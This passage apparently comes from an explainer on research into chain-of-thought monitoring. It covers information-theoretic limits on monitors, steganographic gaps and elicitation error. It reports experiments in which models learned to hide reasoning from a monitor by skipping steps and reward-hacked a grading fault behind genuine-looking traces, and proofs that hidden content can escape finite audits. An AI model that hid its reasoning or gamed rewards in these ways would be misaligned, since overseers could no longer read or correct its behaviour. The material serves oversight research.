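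A simple test of ability would not have revealed the problem, because the same Sentinel did nearly as well on ordinary summaries as was possible given the applicants' finances. Anwar and colleagues suggest reducing elicitation error by fine-tuning the readers or choosing the best of several answers, but an Auditor can never rule out that a better method would reduce the gap further.

Their cipher tests did correct one obvious kind of elicitation error. When every word of the mathematics traces was in cipher, the larger Sentinel solved 27.6% of the problems, compared with 32.2% with no trace. The best decoder would have ignored the trace, so the researchers counted the Sentinel's gain as zero. Without this correction, the normalised gap would have been 1.08, above its theoretical maximum.

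A Receiver could also reduce the gap by deliberately performing badly with the trace, but Anwar and colleagues argue that it would have to match the performance of a Sentinel whose ability it might not know.

The difference between the best decoder and the tested one is part of a broader distinction Wu draws among what any reader could recover, what a reader in a particular family could recover, and what the system in use actually recovers. V-information measures only what a reader in the family could recover.

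A system's failure to answer doesn't show that the information is missing. Wu cites language models that learned to link a name with a description but often failed to produce the name from the description. The models may have lacked the information, or they may only have been unable to retrieve it for that question. But if two situations leave a reader with exactly the same information, no method can reliably tell them apart.

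The distinction affects how an Auditor should treat GPT-5's empty answers. If the aim is to find out whether a cipher can defeat models of that ability, an empty answer is an elicitation error, and the Auditor should ask another way. But if a company plans to use GPT-5 as its monitor with the same prompt, the empty answer is an accurate result, because the monitor will miss the backdoor even if GPT-5 could have found it with a better prompt.

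### How far a practical monitor falls short of an ideal one

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) examines how much accuracy a practical monitor can lose. The monitor reads a model's prompt X and reasoning trace Z to predict an attribute Y of the model's output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

The ideal monitor knows π(o|X,Z), the probability that the model will produce each output o after that prompt and trace. It also knows g(Y|X,o), the probability that the output has the attribute. Its forecast is

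m(Y|X,Z) = Σ<sub>o</sub> π(o|X,Z) g(Y|X,o)

A practical monitor has to replace π and g with its own estimates, q and v. Let ε be the average KL divergence between the ideal forecasts and the practical ones, in nats. The practical monitor's accuracy is then at most √(2ε) below the ideal monitor's, and

ε ≤ E[KL(π ‖ q)] + E[KL(g ‖ v)]

The researchers call E[KL(π ‖ q)] the information gap. It measures how badly the monitor misjudges what the model will do after writing the trace. They use "elicitation error" in a narrower sense than before, for E[KL(g ‖ v)], which measures how badly the monitor would judge the output even if it knew what the output was.

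The limit on lost accuracy can be very loose. Suppose the ideal monitor always gives cheating a probability of 90% and the practical one always gives it 60%. Both predict cheating every time, so they are equally accurate. But ε is 0.226 nats, and the formula allows a difference in accuracy of up to 67 percentage points.

A code can't defeat the ideal monitor, because π already includes everything the model does with its own trace. For a practical monitor, a code increases the information gap, but so can an unfamiliar style or a lack of ability. A large information gap is therefore no clearer a sign of hidden content than a large steganographic gap.

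A model that monitors its own traces has no information gap, since it can use its own probabilities for the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues use this to explain a 2025 finding by Stickland and Korbak that a model trained to write enciphered reasoning was its own best monitor. But an auditor who used self-monitoring would be relying on the model under suspicion.

For current models, the researchers expect elicitation error to cause more failures than the information gap, because models have a limited ability to reason in code. They cite monitors that were misled by justifications in a trace or followed instructions planted for them. If the researchers are right, an Auditor who finds a positive gap should first check whether the Sentinel misjudged text it could read.

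Seeing the trace improves the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2I(Y;Z|X)) over a monitor that sees only the prompt. Even the ideal monitor may gain nothing, because a trace can reveal a lot about the output without revealing the attribute. For example, it might show which variable names a program will use but not whether the program will cheat.

### What a gap of zero leaves open

A model can mislead a monitor by leaving reasoning out of its trace, and this need not produce a steganographic gap. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044. They rewarded it both for correct answers and for traces that made a monitor predict that its answer would be wrong. The model learned to skip steps in the trace and do them internally. The monitor rejected almost every trace, although nearly 60% of the answers were correct. Neither a Receiver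 nor a Sentinel could have read the skipped steps, because they weren't in the trace.

The researchers then added a reward for traces that made the model's answers easier for the model itself to predict. In three of five runs, the model wrote out more of the steps but sometimes included mistakes that it ignored when answering. This is a weak form of steganography, since the model ignored the mistakes and the monitor didn't. Unlike skipping steps, it could produce a positive gap.

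Traces can also become uninformative when nobody rewards the model for fooling a monitor. In another experiment, a grading fault gave full marks to any negative answer to a mathematics problem. A model trained only to earn marks exploited the fault on 99% of the problems, often after reasoning that looked genuine. A monitor that read the traces was right about whether the model was cheating only 32% of the time. The estimated information the traces gave about the answers was no higher than zero, so a comparison of two readers might have found no gap.

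Hidden content can also escape detection when it is in the trace. Anwar and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of auditing tasks, some hidden content produces no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. They also proved that a trace can show no gap in the context the Auditor provides, but a positive gap when the readers receive one more fact, such as whether the model is being tested or what an agent will later find on a web page. These results already assume readers of matched ability and perfect measurements, so better prompts can't remove the problem.

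The proofs show only that such content can exist, not that a model is likely to write it. An audit that uses a set of tasks will miss hidden content only if that content gives the Receiver no help on any of them beyond what the public part of the trace already provides. Adding a task can only reduce what the audit might miss, because any content that produced a gap on the original tasks still produces one.

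Anwar and colleagues therefore recommend using several tasks, each based on a specific threat. An Auditor might check whether a trace helps a reader find a backdoor and whether it shows that the model recognised it was being tested.
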